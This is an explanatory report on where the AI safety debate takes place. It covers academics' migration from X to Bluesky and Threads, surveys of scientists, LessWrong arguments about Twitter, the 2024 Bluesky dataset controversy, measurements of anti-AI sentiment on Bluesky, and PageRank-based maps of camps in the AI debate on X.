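The exact percentages are less certain. The program made many mistakes even on simulated cases, scoring 0.70 out of a perfect 1. The simulations also left out homophily, even though the paired comparison attributed 44 percent of moves by people with a recently joined contact to similarity. Some of the moves labelled as simple contagion were probably made by people with similar tastes acting independently.

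In a separate test, well-connected academics tended to join earlier, as simple contagion predicts. But they would also have found it easier to get an invite code, so the pattern could have arisen without simple contagion.

An academic may join Bluesky because of a single colleague but seems to need to find more of them there to stay. Academics who followed a 10-percentage-point higher share of their available Twitter contacts on their first day stayed active 16 percent longer and wrote nearly 10 percent more posts. Keen users probably look for their friends sooner, so following more people on the first day may not itself have kept them there. Still, the finding is a reason to expect that starter packs help a small field settle on Bluesky.

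### Who deleted their X accounts

By early 2025, 18.6 percent of the academics who had joined Bluesky had deleted their Twitter or X accounts, compared with 11.5 percent of those who had not. Even so, most of the academics who deleted their accounts had not joined Bluesky.

Out of every 1,000 academics, 180 opened a Bluesky account and 820 didn't. The expected deletions are:

180 × 0.186 ≈ 33

820 × 0.115 ≈ 94

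Of the 35,265 deletions, 26,026, or roughly three quarters, were by people with no known Bluesky account. People who joined Bluesky were more likely to delete their Twitter accounts, but there were far fewer of them.

Many others kept their accounts and stopped using them. The table applies the counts from Quelle and colleagues to the same 1,000 academics.

| What happened on X by early 2025 | Joined Bluesky | Not found on Bluesky |
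|---|---|---|
| Deleted the account | 33 | 94 |
| Kept it but became inactive | 26 | 228 |
| Kept it and stayed active | 120 | 498 |

*Figures are rounded, so the first column adds up to 179.*

About 380 of the 1,000 had deleted or abandoned their X accounts, and about 320 of those weren't found on Bluesky. Some may have gone to Mastodon, Threads or LinkedIn, and others may have retired or lost interest in social media. A few were probably on Bluesky under names that the matching missed. The study also counted any account unavailable in 2025 as deleted, so some of those accounts may have been suspended instead.

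Of the 180 academics who joined Bluesky, two thirds were still active on X. Public debate on X lost more from people who stopped posting there and did not appear on Bluesky than from those who joined Bluesky. Finding out why they stopped would take surveys, because account data can't explain it.

### What this means for AI safety researchers

Opening an account also doesn't show where someone posts. *Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump* (Arroyo-Machado, Robinson-Garcia and Torres-Salinas, 2025) counted the accounts that mentioned 14,497 papers from seven journals between January 2024 and March 2025. Over the whole period, X accounted for more than 80 percent of the users who mentioned papers in the general journals *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*. After October 2024 the gap between X and Bluesky narrowed sharply, and more users mentioned two small library and information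 science journals on Bluesky than on X.

Discussion of research had therefore begun to spread across the two sites, at least for a few months. But the count includes everyone who linked to a paper, not only researchers, and doesn't measure how many people posted on both sites. Much AI safety work also appears first as preprints, company reports or forum posts, which the study didn't cover.

Quelle and colleagues tracked mainly established, full-time scholars who publish regularly. Their sample leaves out independent researchers who write mainly on LessWrong and most researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two groups that do much of the arguing about AI safety.

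None of these studies therefore shows what share of AI safety researchers joined Bluesky or left X. The 15.7 percent for engineering and computer science is a starting point for a guess, but the true figure could be much higher or lower. The tracking also ended in early 2025, before Bluesky lost about half of its monthly app users, so some of the academics who joined may have since stopped using it.

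Many Alignment Forum authors use their real names, so researchers could get a better estimate by searching for them in Bluesky's public data, using Quelle and colleagues' method. Finding out whether those authors still post on X would be harder and more expensive.

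## What researchers and writers say about leaving, staying and returning

In surveys of scientists in general, and in interviews, researchers have explained why they left X or stayed on it. Several people in the AI debate have explained on LessWrong and in newsletters why they avoid X, stay on it or have gone back, and they tend to worry about different things.

### Three surveys of scientists

*Nature* surveyed researchers in 2023 and published the results that August. Nearly 9,200 people replied, according to Popular Science's *Elon Musk’s management is killing Science Twitter*. Hiltzik (2023) reported in *Scientists used to love Twitter* that more than half had spent less time on Twitter over the previous six months, but just under 7 percent had stopped using it.

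Another *Nature* poll had very different results by January 2025. Of more than 5,300 self-described scientists, 70 percent said they did not use X, according to Boing Boing's *Scientists are flocking to Bluesky because of fewer Nazis* (2025). The article says 52.5 percent had used X and left, but it is unclear whether that is a share of all respondents or of the 70 percent. If it is the latter, about 37 percent of respondents had left. Neither figure justifies the article's statement that most scientists have left X for Bluesky, because people who had just made that move had more reason than others to answer.

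*Scientists No Longer Find Twitter Professionally Useful, and Have Switched to Bluesky* (2025) reports a third, far more detailed survey, in which Shiffman and Wester questioned 813 professional scientists, science communicators and educators. Only 11.4 percent still actively used X. Another 48.0 percent had kept their accounts but used them much less or not at all, and 39.9 percent had deleted theirs.

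These figures can't describe scientists in general, because participants had to have used Twitter in the past and be using Bluesky now. This excluded everyone who had stayed on X alone, and about half of the academics Quelle and colleagues tracked were still active on X with no known Bluesky account. Shiffman and Wester acknowledge that it also excluded people who had left for Mastodon or given up social media.

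Even compared with other academics on Bluesky, the respondents had left X at a high rate:

| X account | Respondents to Shiffman and Wester | Academics on Bluesky in the data of Quelle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 39.9% | 18.6% |
| Kept, but little used or inactive | 48.0% | about 14% |
| Active | 11.4% | about 67% |

Recruitment probably accounts for much of the gap. David Shiffman, who had already advised scientists to abandon Twitter, advertised the survey for a month through his accounts on both sites, and other well-followed scientists passed it on. Scientists who had quit X could still see the invitation on Bluesky, but those who had tried Bluesky and gone back to X no longer qualified. The survey's wording also matters, because someone who posts on X twice a month might count as active in account data but truthfully report using it much less.

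Some respondents moved to Bluesky but posted little there. The median respondent had written 75 posts, and a quarter had written 15 or fewer, although nearly half of those who gave a joining date had been there since 2023.

### Colleagues, politics and harassment

About 60 percent of the respondents joined Bluesky both because they liked what they had heard about it and because they wanted to avoid Twitter's new drawbacks. Another 32 percent mainly wanted to get away from Twitter, and only 4 percent joined for Bluesky's advantages alone.

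When Shiffman and Wester let people explain in their own words why they joined, the most common answer, given by about 44 percent, was that someone had invited them or that the scientific community was already moving. Thirty percent mentioned their dislike of Musk, 28 percent Twitter's declining usefulness, and 11 percent extremism. The most common answer fits the account data, which show that academics often joined soon after one of their contacts did.

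The dates suggest that politics mattered more than those percentages imply. About 30 percent of respondents began using Bluesky more than Twitter in November 2024, the month the United States elected Donald Trump. Someone who followed colleagues to Bluesky that month may have been following people who left because of the election. But X also weakened its blocking rule that month and introduced terms of service that let it train AI models on users' posts. Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford, told The Transmitter that he deleted all 9,000 of his posts because of those terms (*‘Huge influx’ of neuroscientists migrates to Bluesky*, 2024).

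The Transmitter also interviewed Kelsey Nemec, a neuroscientist in Seattle, who had stayed on X because people in her field missed things if they weren't there. She felt able to leave once many of her colleagues had moved together. Her experience complicates the finding that one contact is often enough to make an academic join Bluesky, because leaving X can depend on what most of the field does.

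Only 6.5 percent of Shiffman and Wester's respondents wrote, without prompting, that Twitter had become unpleasant or hostile. Nearly three times as many complained that the feed showed them things they didn't want to see. But averages are a poor guide to harassment because the worst of it falls on a few people, including Shiffman. *Bluesky now platform of choice for science community* quotes him as saying, "I use social media to talk about fish." He explained that on Twitter this brought threats to murder his family because they are Jewish.

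The survey is less clear about reach. Respondents had a median of 1,000 followers at their peak on Twitter and 650 on Bluesky, so the typical person had rebuilt about two thirds of their audience within a year or two. Three quarters of those who had used Twitter to meet others in their field now found it much less useful for that, and two thirds of those who had used it to follow new research found it much less useful for that purpose. But respondents had mostly stopped using the site, and some of the decline they reported may have come from their own absence.

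Who follows a researcher can matter more than how many people do. Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist in Dublin, worried that scientists who moved to Bluesky were retreating to the ivory tower. In a Bluesky post, Surya Ganguli, a Stanford researcher who works on brains and AI, urged scientists to defend public research funding on X, where people were questioning its value. Nicole Rust, a psychologist in Pennsylvania, agreed that policymakers and the public were still on X but didn't think any scientist had a duty to be there. She planned to post on both sites.

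### Whether Twitter damages thinking

Most of the surveyed scientists were unhappy with what Twitter had become. Some LessWrong members object to how Twitter works, regardless of who owns it. In 2024, LessWrong members argued over whether more of them should open Twitter accounts and make the case for AI safety there.

One member advised against using Twitter at all, arguing that it gets people used to seeking approval through rapid posts and reactions, until their own thoughts become short, vague and preoccupied with status. On this view, alignment researchers would have the most to lose because they need to think clearly about hard problems.

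Another member thought people would be fine on Twitter as long as it wasn't the centre of their social life. They could write long posts, share old ones and stay reasonable while their opponents were nasty. This member argued that the worst users embarrass themselves every day, so a calm person only has to keep turning up, occasionally point that out, and be the alternative that onlookers prefer.

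Someone else pointed out that few LessWrong readers are alignment researchers. Many of the others, they said, were probably already on Twitter or had similar time to spare, and this finally gave them a small way to help. The critic replied that Twitter would harm anyone's habits of thought, however much time they had, and that influence there wasn't worth losing the ability to reason well.

The two sides came closest to agreeing when a member suggested thinking and writing offline and using Twitter only to post the result. The critic accepted that this was less harmful, because it avoids the quick back-and-forth. But the other side hoped that calm people would win over onlookers in those exchanges, so a researcher who follows this advice gives up much of that benefit.

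There is little evidence for either claim. The experiments on Twitter's feed measured mood, political attitudes and whom people followed, but not how well anyone reasoned. Several members described their own experience, including one who had blocked the site for more than half of the previous two years. When visiting, this member often found people they respected arguing with opponents who had chosen their positions for political reasons.

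In *jws's shortform* on the EA Forum, jws praised a user called Agustín for explaining effective altruist ideas clearly and calmly on Twitter. This shows that an ally noticed, but not whether any critic or undecided reader did, and Twitter's ranking in 2023 favored angry posts over calm ones.

In another LessWrong exchange, an alignment researcher argued that people who have studied a question for years will rarely change their minds because of a short chain of comments, and that only private conversation in person works well for settling such disagreements. The researcher thought LessWrong was among the least bad alternatives, and that Twitter mostly rewarded low-effort attacks, as it had during the fight over Sam Altman's dismissal.

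A second researcher disagreed after thinking about this for about a year. Quintin Pope's arguments had once led this researcher to abandon, within two weeks, a view of alignment that had taken four years to form. They talked mostly in comments on shared Google documents. The researcher concluded that people in public comment sections spend a lot of effort on not looking wrong and forget to look for the truth. If that is right, audience size matters more than message length, and X would be a particularly hard place to concede a point because it has the largest audience.

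### Why some people post only on X

In a later LessWrong thread, a reader who refused to join X asked why some writers close to the community published so much on X and nowhere else. The reader's main example was Yudkowsky, who was much more active on X than on the forum he had founded. The reader followed him through a mirror site that shows X posts to people without accounts. The site no longer worked for another writer's posts because she had restricted them to approved followers.

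The reader proposed that LessWrong copy selected X posts into Quick Takes, its section for short posts, or offer a tool that authors could set up in five minutes. Some members liked the idea, and one preferred a weekly summary. Others doubted that the posts belonged on LessWrong. One feared that a section with even looser standards would draw people away from writing full posts, since some already used Quick Takes to avoid the stricter judgment of full posts.

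One member who posts often on X, mostly in reply to other people, answered that it made no sense to copy those replies to LessWrong. They were meant much more to convince the audience or correct the record than to have a conversation with the recipient. The member found this a little sad but believed it improved public debate overall.

If many people on X reply for this reason, a count of replies between AI safety researchers and their critics will overstate how much the two groups try to persuade each other. LeCun and Yudkowsky's 2023 argument was partly this kind of performance.

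Writing for an audience can also put off friendly readers. One person in the thread had learned a lot from Yudkowsky's early essays, but his X posts left them frustrated and angry at other groups. Others stressed that he puts real effort into many of his X posts, and some have reappeared on LessWrong as full posts. He therefore publishes both careful writing and quarrels on X, and LessWrong members who stay off X see only what someone reposts.

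### Going back to X for the AI debate

Casey Newton, a technology journalist who runs the newsletter Platformer, returned to X because of AI after about three years away. He had used Twitter to tell jokes about technology, gain followers and promote his work to them, according to a passage quoted by 512 Pixels. After Musk's takeover, he worried that Musk's posts might lead someone to assault one of Musk's former employees, and he couldn't go on joking as if nothing were happening. He also hoped people would build something better. A Platformer column, "Why journalists can't quit Twitter", urged the media to create alternatives.

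On 6 October 2026, Newton wrote about "slinking back to X" in the second half of *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026). He didn't think the site had improved and still advised anyone who could avoid posting there to do so, but he had run out of alternatives. In a passage quoted in *Watching X* (Reece, 2026), he wrote that the AI product and policy community "simply refuses to move away from X". He expected the next year to be decisive for AI policy and safety, and he felt that trying to influence the discussion without X or Substack was like fighting with both hands tied.

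The technology writer Karl Bode (2026), in *Casey Newton And John Gruber Slink Back To Elon Musk’s Right-Wing Propaganda*, rejected the explanation that Newton needed X to report well on AI. He suspected that Newton wanted more engagement and an audience of AI enthusiasts who would be more receptive to his views. Bode added that Bluesky often sends more readers to news stories than X does.

Bode is right that Newton could report on AI without posting on X. The main part of the same column describes a conference in Berkeley, where Newton heard several speakers suggest limits on how intelligent future AI systems may become. A few weeks earlier, he wrote another column, *The AI safety vibe shift*, about a resignation announced in an X post with 159 million views.

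Newton, however, complained that he couldn't influence the discussion from outside, and visits to news stories don't measure influence. More readers from Bluesky are of little use to a writer who wants a few particular people at AI companies to see an objection and answer it. Bode's suspicion about engagement may still be correct, because returning to X would help with both engagement and influence. Newton also discloses in his columns that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

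Manton Reece, who runs the blogging service Micro.blog, watched this with some regret. In July 2026 he considered letting his customers cross-post to X again, but dropped the plan after complaints. By October the technology writers Federico Viticci and John Voorhees had returned to X, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who had never posted on Twitter, had begun posting there. Reece believed that X was doomed in the long run but that its AI community was growing.

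A year earlier, Reece (2025) had written that AI researchers wouldn't move to more open platforms because people there would only criticise them. Newton's explanation was instead that the AI community stays on X and everyone else has to come to it. Both could be true, since a researcher may stay on X for the colleagues and also fear criticism elsewhere.

Neither explanation fits easily with the account data, in which academics who had tweeted about AI were more likely than similar colleagues to join Bluesky. But AI researchers could have accounts on both sites and still do their arguing on X. Newton and Reece may also have been describing different people, such as company staff and policy advisers, whom the study of academics mostly left out.

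Some critics of the AI industry now post where the people they criticize are unlikely to reply. One critic announced a co-written guide to avoiding human-like descriptions of AI on the network of servers that includes Mastodon, and the announcement complained about industry boosters and "AGI-cult members". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that could match people at most mental work. On X, some of the people criticized might have replied within the hour, though perhaps mainly to address their own followers.

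## How AI and AI safety are discussed on Bluesky and Threads

AI researchers who tried Bluesky in late 2024 soon learned, largely from a dispute over a dataset, that many of its users disliked AI. The dispute had nothing to do with loss of control or human extinction, but it put off some of the people who might have brought the AI safety debate to Bluesky.

### The million-post dataset

On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien, a machine-learning librarian at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets, announced on Bluesky that he had published a dataset of one million of the site's posts. He had collected them from Bluesky's "firehose", a public stream of everything users post. 404 Media reported that evening that the dataset showed who had written each post and when. Van Strien meant the dataset for research, and his description ruled out using it to build bots, generate fake content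 or extract personal information.

Hundreds of people replied angrily. Some accused him of theft, some wanted legal action, and some sent death threats. He deleted the data within about twelve hours and apologised. He wrote that he had wanted to support tools for the platform but had "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection". Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024) dates the apology to 27 November.

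Eugene Yan, who writes about machine learning, looked up some of the critics for *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*. At least a dozen were artists, writers or musicians, and several said in their profiles that they opposed AI. One commenter wrote that many artists had joined Bluesky solely to keep their work from being scraped. Other critics posted adult material and may have worried that copies would remain after they deleted their posts. Yan estimated that these two groups made up only 10 to 20 percent of the critics. Most of the rest had ordinary profiles and posted about everyday life, so the anger extended beyond people whose income AI threatens.

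Yan thought van Strien meant well and pointed out that nobody had stolen anything, since the posts were public and anyone could use the firehose. Others in the field added that a million posts hardly matter for training a language model. At about 30 words each, they come to 30 million words, while companies train large models on trillions.

The critics' best argument, which applies however many posts are collected, is that someone who writes a public post agrees to let people read it, but not to have it stored under their name in a file from which they can't remove it. Neil Brown, a lawyer quoted in 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now*, said that whether European data protection law applies to such a dataset depends partly on where the collector and the users are. But he rejected the idea that the law treats personal data as "fair game" once people have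 made it public.

Researchers had already published far more Bluesky data than van Strien did. *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight* (2024) came with about 235 million posts from over four million accounts, roughly 81 percent of all accounts at the time. The researchers had anonymised the posts and explained how users could ask to be left out, according to 404 Media. For *A Blue Start* (2025), a dataset of who follows whom on Bluesky, researchers removed user identifiers and kept only the date of each event. Ethics boards at two American universities let them proceed without users' consent. The researchers said that getting everyone's consent would arguably put privacy at greater risk than collecting public data.

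By that standard, van Strien conceded too much about consent in his apology, and his more serious mistake was leaving the names in, but it is unclear how much removing them would have protected him. His dataset also differed from the earlier one because it was labelled for machine learning and appeared just after a large wave of newcomers had joined.

Later releases made the critics' suspicions look reasonable. Within a day, someone published two million posts and said the goal was to have fun. Bluesky suspended that person's account and then restored it. Others released sets of 8 million, 20 million and 298 million posts, and the description of the largest set mocked the people who had complained. Some of this was trolling by users of X, where the story had spread.

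Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, had led Google's ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru. She thanked Bluesky users for raising the problem and wrote, "Let's make informed consent a real thing." Bluesky said it was exploring ways for users to give or refuse consent.

### Blocklists on both sides

Because van Strien worked at Hugging Face, users added many of his colleagues to anti-AI blocklists. Yan didn't work there but was added to one too. He then started his own list of accounts that were both anti-AI and abusive. One user on the list shared it with about 20,000 followers, and Yan received hostile comments even under a Thanksgiving message. Other users asked to be added to the list.

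Some people in AI told Yan they were reluctant to use Bluesky after this. One had expected it to become "the next data twitter" and was now pausing. Another had been curious about the site but no longer wanted to join. Yan had been a target himself and chose which comments to quote, so the comments are not evidence of how many people left. He stayed on both Bluesky and Twitter because the people he wanted to talk to were on both.

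The lists have grown since. In April 2026 the technology site Manual do Usuário complained that a technical adviser to Bluesky subscribed to a blocklist of more than 300,000 anti-AI profiles. If everyone on the list still used Bluesky, which is unlikely, they would make up about 11 percent of the accounts active in a week of November 2026. A list that size almost certainly includes people who never abused anyone, so its subscribers stop seeing those people's objections as well as the threats.

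Unlike most platforms, Bluesky makes blocks public. *Who's Blocking Whom?* (2026) used more than three million blocks to predict which accounts a user would block. The paper wasn't about AI, but the same records could show how many of Bluesky's AI researchers and their critics can no longer see each other's posts.

### Half a million posts about AI

A researcher on a fellowship tried to measure how Bluesky users talk about AI and posted the results on LessWrong in November 2025. The researcher compared Bluesky with Truth Social, Donald Trump's network, using the two sites to represent the American left and right. *Echoes in the Sky* (2026) reports that early studies had found Bluesky's users to be predominantly left-leaning.

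The researcher downloaded about 500,000 Bluesky posts containing AI-related keywords, and a colleague collected about 70,000 from Truth Social. After they removed posts that weren't really about AI as a technology, OpenAI's GPT-5 extracted about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts per site, each with a label for its attitude to AI. On Bluesky, 64 percent of claims were "very negative", compared with 15 percent on Truth Social. Even searching by hand, the researcher struggled to find Bluesky posts that clearly presented AI as a force for good.

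A program then grouped similar claims and picked out 30 subjects that users of both sites discussed, across 3,460 posts. GPT-5 listed 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement, with some repetition. Bluesky users mostly treated AI as an overpromised bubble and its use as a moral failing. Truth Social users were more divided, and some wanted a politically neutral AI tool.

Bluesky users mostly ridiculed AI safety concerns. One researcher found only hate there for Eliezer Yudkowsky, his MIRI colleague Nate Soares and *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid arrival of superintelligence, but found some people on Truth Social citing them in good faith.

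The ridicule makes some sense coming from people who believe that language models barely work, since to them a warning about superintelligence sounds like an advertisement for the companies that make the models. To persuade these skeptics, a safety researcher would first have to argue about what current systems can do, which is a different argument from the one Yudkowsky had with LeCun.

Users of the two sites did share several worries. They distrusted technology billionaires and feared that governments and companies would use AI for surveillance, that deepfakes would spread falsehoods, and that reliance on AI would weaken people's thinking. The researcher urged AI safety advocates to build on these concerns before the subject became as partisan as other issues in American politics.

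### What keywords and machine labels can distort

The 64 percent figure doesn't separate people who dismiss AI safety from people who work on it. An AI safety researcher who writes that advanced AI could kill everyone and an illustrator who writes that image generators are useless and ugly have both made very negative claims about AI. The finding that Bluesky users ridicule AI safety comes from the comparison of subjects and the researcher's own reading, and has no percentage attached to it.

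The 64 percent is also a share of claims, not of people or posts. If five angry posts make three claims each and five calm posts make one each, the angry posts are half of the total but supply 15 of the 20 claims, or 75 percent. People who post often skew the share in a similar way. In *Echoes in the Sky*, which covers posts about Trump, the average Bluesky user wrote 28 of them, but the standard deviation was 256, so a small number of people must have written far more.

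Keyword searches, like the hashtag searches in the earlier Twitter studies, miss replies that don't name the subject. A complaint about "AI slop" always names it, so these searches probably underrepresent technical conversations between researchers.

GPT-5 also sometimes cited a joking or sarcastic post as evidence for a view when the writer meant the opposite. Such errors could be common on a site where people often mock AI. They would affect the lists of agreements and disagreements more than the gap between the sites, which is probably too wide for mislabelled jokes to explain. The researcher was less confident in the Truth Social results because there were fewer posts, and warned that heavier filtering of the larger Bluesky collection might have affected the comparison.

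### First-hand accounts since 2025

The programmer Steve Klabnik described one reason AI researchers find these discussions frustrating. In *I am disappointed in the AI discourse* (2025), he recalled seeing a post at the top of his Bluesky feed that said ChatGPT can't search the web. At the time, ChatGPT was searching the web for him in another browser tab, and it gave a pretty good answer. Such an error is easy to correct only if the people who share the post are willing to read a correction.

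A few months later, Reece watched the technology writer Anil Dash try to discuss AI with nuance among many sceptics on Bluesky. Reece admired the attempt but concluded AI was so divisive that debate was doing more harm than good.

Bluesky the company has met the same hostility. When it introduced an AI tool called Attie in March 2026, what looked like the vast majority of users reacted with disgust, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI*. People who dislike a product have more reason to comment than people who don't mind it, so the replies may exaggerate how widespread the disgust was.

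Others have had a better time. One person who had posted about AI on Bluesky for over a year agreed that the typical user was hostile but had enjoyed watching an AI community grow there. They advised newcomers not to begin with "I know Bluesky doesn't like AI, but...", because expecting a bad reception often produces one. Another regular has met AI agents with their own accounts mainly on Bluesky, where their owners let them post in public. A newcomer's experience probably depends a good deal on whether enthusiasts or opponents see their first post.

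### One argument with 2,900 participants

Brendan Bartanen, a professor of education, ignored that advice. In November 2026, soon after the US midterm elections, he posted a challenge to AI sceptics on Bluesky, compared AI to a genie out of the bottle, and predicted that people would tar and feather him. He had few followers and considered five likes a success. The post got more comments than likes, and most of the comments were critical.

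In *What I learned arguing about AI on Bluesky*, Bartanen (2026) used Bluesky's public data to reconstruct what followed, tracing about 7,000 posts by 2,900 accounts. The average participant wrote between two and three posts of about 31 words each. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 then devised a set of categories, and copies of the model sorted the posts into nine main arguments.

The genie metaphor appeared in 134 posts, and many of their writers told Bartanen that genies do go back into bottles. Others compared AI to cryptocurrency, digital collectibles, Segways, asbestos and cigarettes. These comparisons imply two different objections. The Segway was a fashionable invention that most people turned out not to need, so anyone who thinks AI is similar can wait for the fashion to pass. Asbestos was useful and widespread, but governments restricted it because it killed people. Someone who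 thinks AI resembles asbestos wants rules, as many AI safety researchers do, though usually because of different dangers.

Before he posted, Bartanen had the impression that most Bluesky users saw AI as a fad that billionaires were forcing on them, with tiny benefits and huge costs. He acknowledged that this impression depended on his own views, the feed and the accounts he followed, which were mostly academics'. His dataset has a similar bias because it started from a single provocative post and grew through the replies. People who agreed with him or didn't care had little reason to join in, so the dataset can't show how common critics are, though it is a good record of how they argue.

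Using Claude to sort criticism of products like Claude is also somewhat awkward. Bartanen published the procedure and the public posts on a website where anyone can check the categories and report mistakes. His analysis included posts whose writers had asked that only logged-in users see them, but the site hides those. People can also ask him to remove their posts, an option van Strien's critics had wanted.

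Despite the tone, Bartanen considered the debate useful. He had several exchanges in good faith and believed he now understood the academics who oppose AI better. *Bluesky lost half its active users* (Lagidze, 2026) suggests that the site is "a bubble with nobody to fight", though Lagidze had never used it. Bartanen's experience counts against that, at least on AI, where a dissenter can get thousands of replies within days. But the discussion was scattered across hundreds of threads, so nobody who hadn't watched it happen could have followed it. Bartanen needed a language model to collect it in one place, whereas LessWrong's software would have kept it under a single post.

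### Science posts on Bluesky and X

Bluesky posts should read differently from X posts if Bluesky is mainly used by academics to talk to each other. Atanasov (2026), in *Frontiers in Research Metrics and Analytics*, compared 8,697 Bluesky posts with 348,900 X posts from the same period, all in English and containing the word "science".

| | Bluesky | X |
|---|---|---|
| Words per post | 30.6 | 28.7 |
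| Words per sentence | 15.98 | 14.54 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 10.02 | 9.07 |
| "You" and similar words, per 100 words | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| "I", "we" and similar words, per 100 words | 2.55 | 2.08 |
| Posts classified as academic | 16.6% | 12.7% |

Bluesky posts were also more likely to keep to a single discipline. Atanasov takes the differences as a sign that scientists on Bluesky write more for their peers and those on X more for a general audience, but he didn't measure who read the posts.

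Most of the differences are small. The standard formula for reading level is

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Bluesky's sentences were 1.44 words longer on average, which accounts for 0.39 × 1.44 ≈ 0.56 of the 0.95 grades by which Bluesky appeared harder to read. The largest relative difference is in "you", which writers on X used about 65 percent more often. This is consistent with the LessWrong member's comment that replies on X were meant mostly for the audience, although writers can also use "you" in insults.

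These findings are only loosely relevant to AI safety. A researcher sharing a paper on detecting deception in language models would seldom use the word "science", while someone defending vaccines might use it constantly. More than 80 percent of the posts on both sites weren't academic. According to bskycheck, politics accounted for 52 percent of the topics that trended on Bluesky in one week of November 2026, compared with 7 percent for science and technology. Many users will therefore see arguments about AI in a feed full of politics, and will view an AI company first as an ally or enemy of the government.

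### Threads

Threads is far larger than Bluesky, but there is much less evidence about AI debate on it, partly because it has no equivalent of Bluesky's firehose.

In June 2026, Meta announced that Threads had 500 million monthly users and credited the app's topic-based "communities" for its recent growth (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Threads app now has half a billion monthly users*). On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that Threads had overtaken X. He gave no new figure, and the two companies count users differently. A SpaceX filing put X at 550 million users but didn't define "user" (Ehsan, 2026, *Meta's Threads Now Has More Monthly Users Than X*).

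Outside estimates suggest that whether Threads or X has more daily users depends on the device. In October 2025 Threads had 128.2 million daily users on phones worldwide and X had 124.7 million. On the web, X had 141.7 million and Threads had 7.6 million. X also led on phones in the United States, by 21.4 million to 16.6 million. Researchers and company staff who follow arguments at a desk would be among the web users, but the estimates don't distinguish them from other users and are now more than a year old.

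Threads' user count is a poor measure of how many people moved there from the AI debate on X, because many of its new users come from Instagram. Someone who joins to discuss books and never used Twitter adds to it without reducing the number of people in the debate on X.

Yann LeCun, a well-known participant in the AI debate, posted on Threads while he worked at Meta. In January 2025 he argued there that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that open models were overtaking closed ones. He is only one example, and he had an obvious reason to use his employer's site. His posts don't show whether AI safety researchers answered him there.

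In a September 2026 interview, Zuckerberg said he still used X as well as Threads because the two had different communities, and many of the AI industry people he wanted to reach were still active on X. This is especially telling because he would gain from saying the opposite. *Threads might be bigger than X, says Zuckerberg* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that he posts the same things on both. Someone who uses only Threads can therefore read what he writes about AI, but would miss any replies that people in the industry post on X.

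## Maps of who follows whom and who writes papers together

Follow networks offer a partial check on Zuckerberg's remark that many people in the AI industry are still active on X. They can also show whether AI safety researchers and their critics are likely to see each other's posts. Several maps of AI accounts have appeared since late 2025, all after the upheaval at Twitter. Each mapmaker had to decide who counts as part of the debate.

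### How PageRank scores an account

A mapmaker starts with a few accounts, downloads the list of everyone they follow, then does the same for the accounts on that list, and so on. Within a few steps the map holds tens of thousands of accounts, many of them unrelated to AI. Ranking them by number of followers would put film stars and football clubs at the top.

PageRank, which Google's founders invented to rank web pages, also takes account of who the followers are. Each account divides its score equally among the accounts it follows, and its own new score is the sum of what it receives:

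score of an account = sum, over its followers, of (follower's score ÷ number of accounts the follower follows)

Suppose a network has three accounts. Ana follows Ben and Carla, Ben follows Carla, and Carla follows Ana. Each starts with a score of 1/3. In the first round, Ana receives all of Carla's 1/3. Ben receives half of Ana's, or 1/6. Carla receives the other half of Ana's and all of Ben's, or 1/2. After many rounds, the scores settle at 0.4 for Ana, 0.2 for Ben and 0.4 for Carla.

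Ana and Ben have one follower each, but Ana's score is twice as high because her follower, Carla, follows nobody else and gives Ana her whole score. Ben's follower is Ana, who splits her score between two people. Standard PageRank also divides 15 percent of the total score equally among all accounts in every round, so that an account without followers keeps a small score. With that rule, the scores are about 0.39 for Ana, 0.21 for Ben and 0.40 for Carla.

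Someone with a modest audience can therefore rank high if the right people follow them. On one map of AI accounts on X, an OpenAI employee with about 12,000 followers ranked around 110th, ahead of many people with far larger audiences.

A high PageRank score doesn't mean that someone's posts are good, because the formula doesn't take into account what anyone writes. The map's creator also had a language model rate each person's twenty latest posts for insight and objectivity, and the ratings didn't appear to correlate with rank. This is weak evidence, since the ratings could vary from one run to the next.

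### Five camps on X

The most informative map of the debate on X appeared in November 2025, in the same LessWrong post as the comparison of Bluesky with Truth Social. The map's maker started with about 50 accounts known for good discussion of AI and used PageRank to expand the network. To keep out accounts that were merely popular, the maker used a language model to score up to 1,000 posts from each account on how much of the content was about AI and how good it was.

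The maker then collected about 400,000 posts from the top 740 or so accounts, all written after 1 March 2023. A language model summarised each person's views on AI, and sorting the summaries by similarity produced five camps:

| Camp | View of advanced AI | What its members favour |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic Safety Establishment | It will arrive within five to ten years and could be catastrophic, but people can manage the risk | Safety institutes, outside audits and continued development |
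| High P(doom)ers | Superintelligence will kill everyone by default, and current alignment methods will fail | An international halt, tracking of AI chips, public protest |
| Frontier Capability Maximizers | Larger models and more computing power will lead to AGI, and developers can make it safe as they go | Huge data centres and fast product releases |
| Open Source Democratizers | The main danger is that a few companies will control it | Open models, and rules for how people use AI instead of rules for models |
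| Paradigm Skeptics | Language models lack basic parts of intelligence, so AGI isn't close | Work on present harms such as bias and labour exploitation |

The first two camps would both count as AI safety, but they disagree about whether anyone should build the technology. A company safety researcher who wants better audits may have more in common with the third camp than with the second. Describing the debate as safety researchers against everyone else hides this disagreement.

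AI ethics researchers would mostly be in the fifth camp, together with people whose objection is purely technical, because both groups doubt that AGI is near. That is a weak basis for an alliance. A roboticist who thinks language models can't understand the physical world may have no interest in biased hiring software.

Effective accelerationists have no camp of their own. They could be spread across the third and fourth camps, or the choice of starting accounts and the quality score may have excluded many of them.

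The camps are based on what people wrote, so they don't show who follows whom. Members of the second and fifth camps might follow each other in large numbers or hardly at all. The maker had already collected the follow lists and labels needed to count follows between camps, and that count would be the most useful addition to this map.

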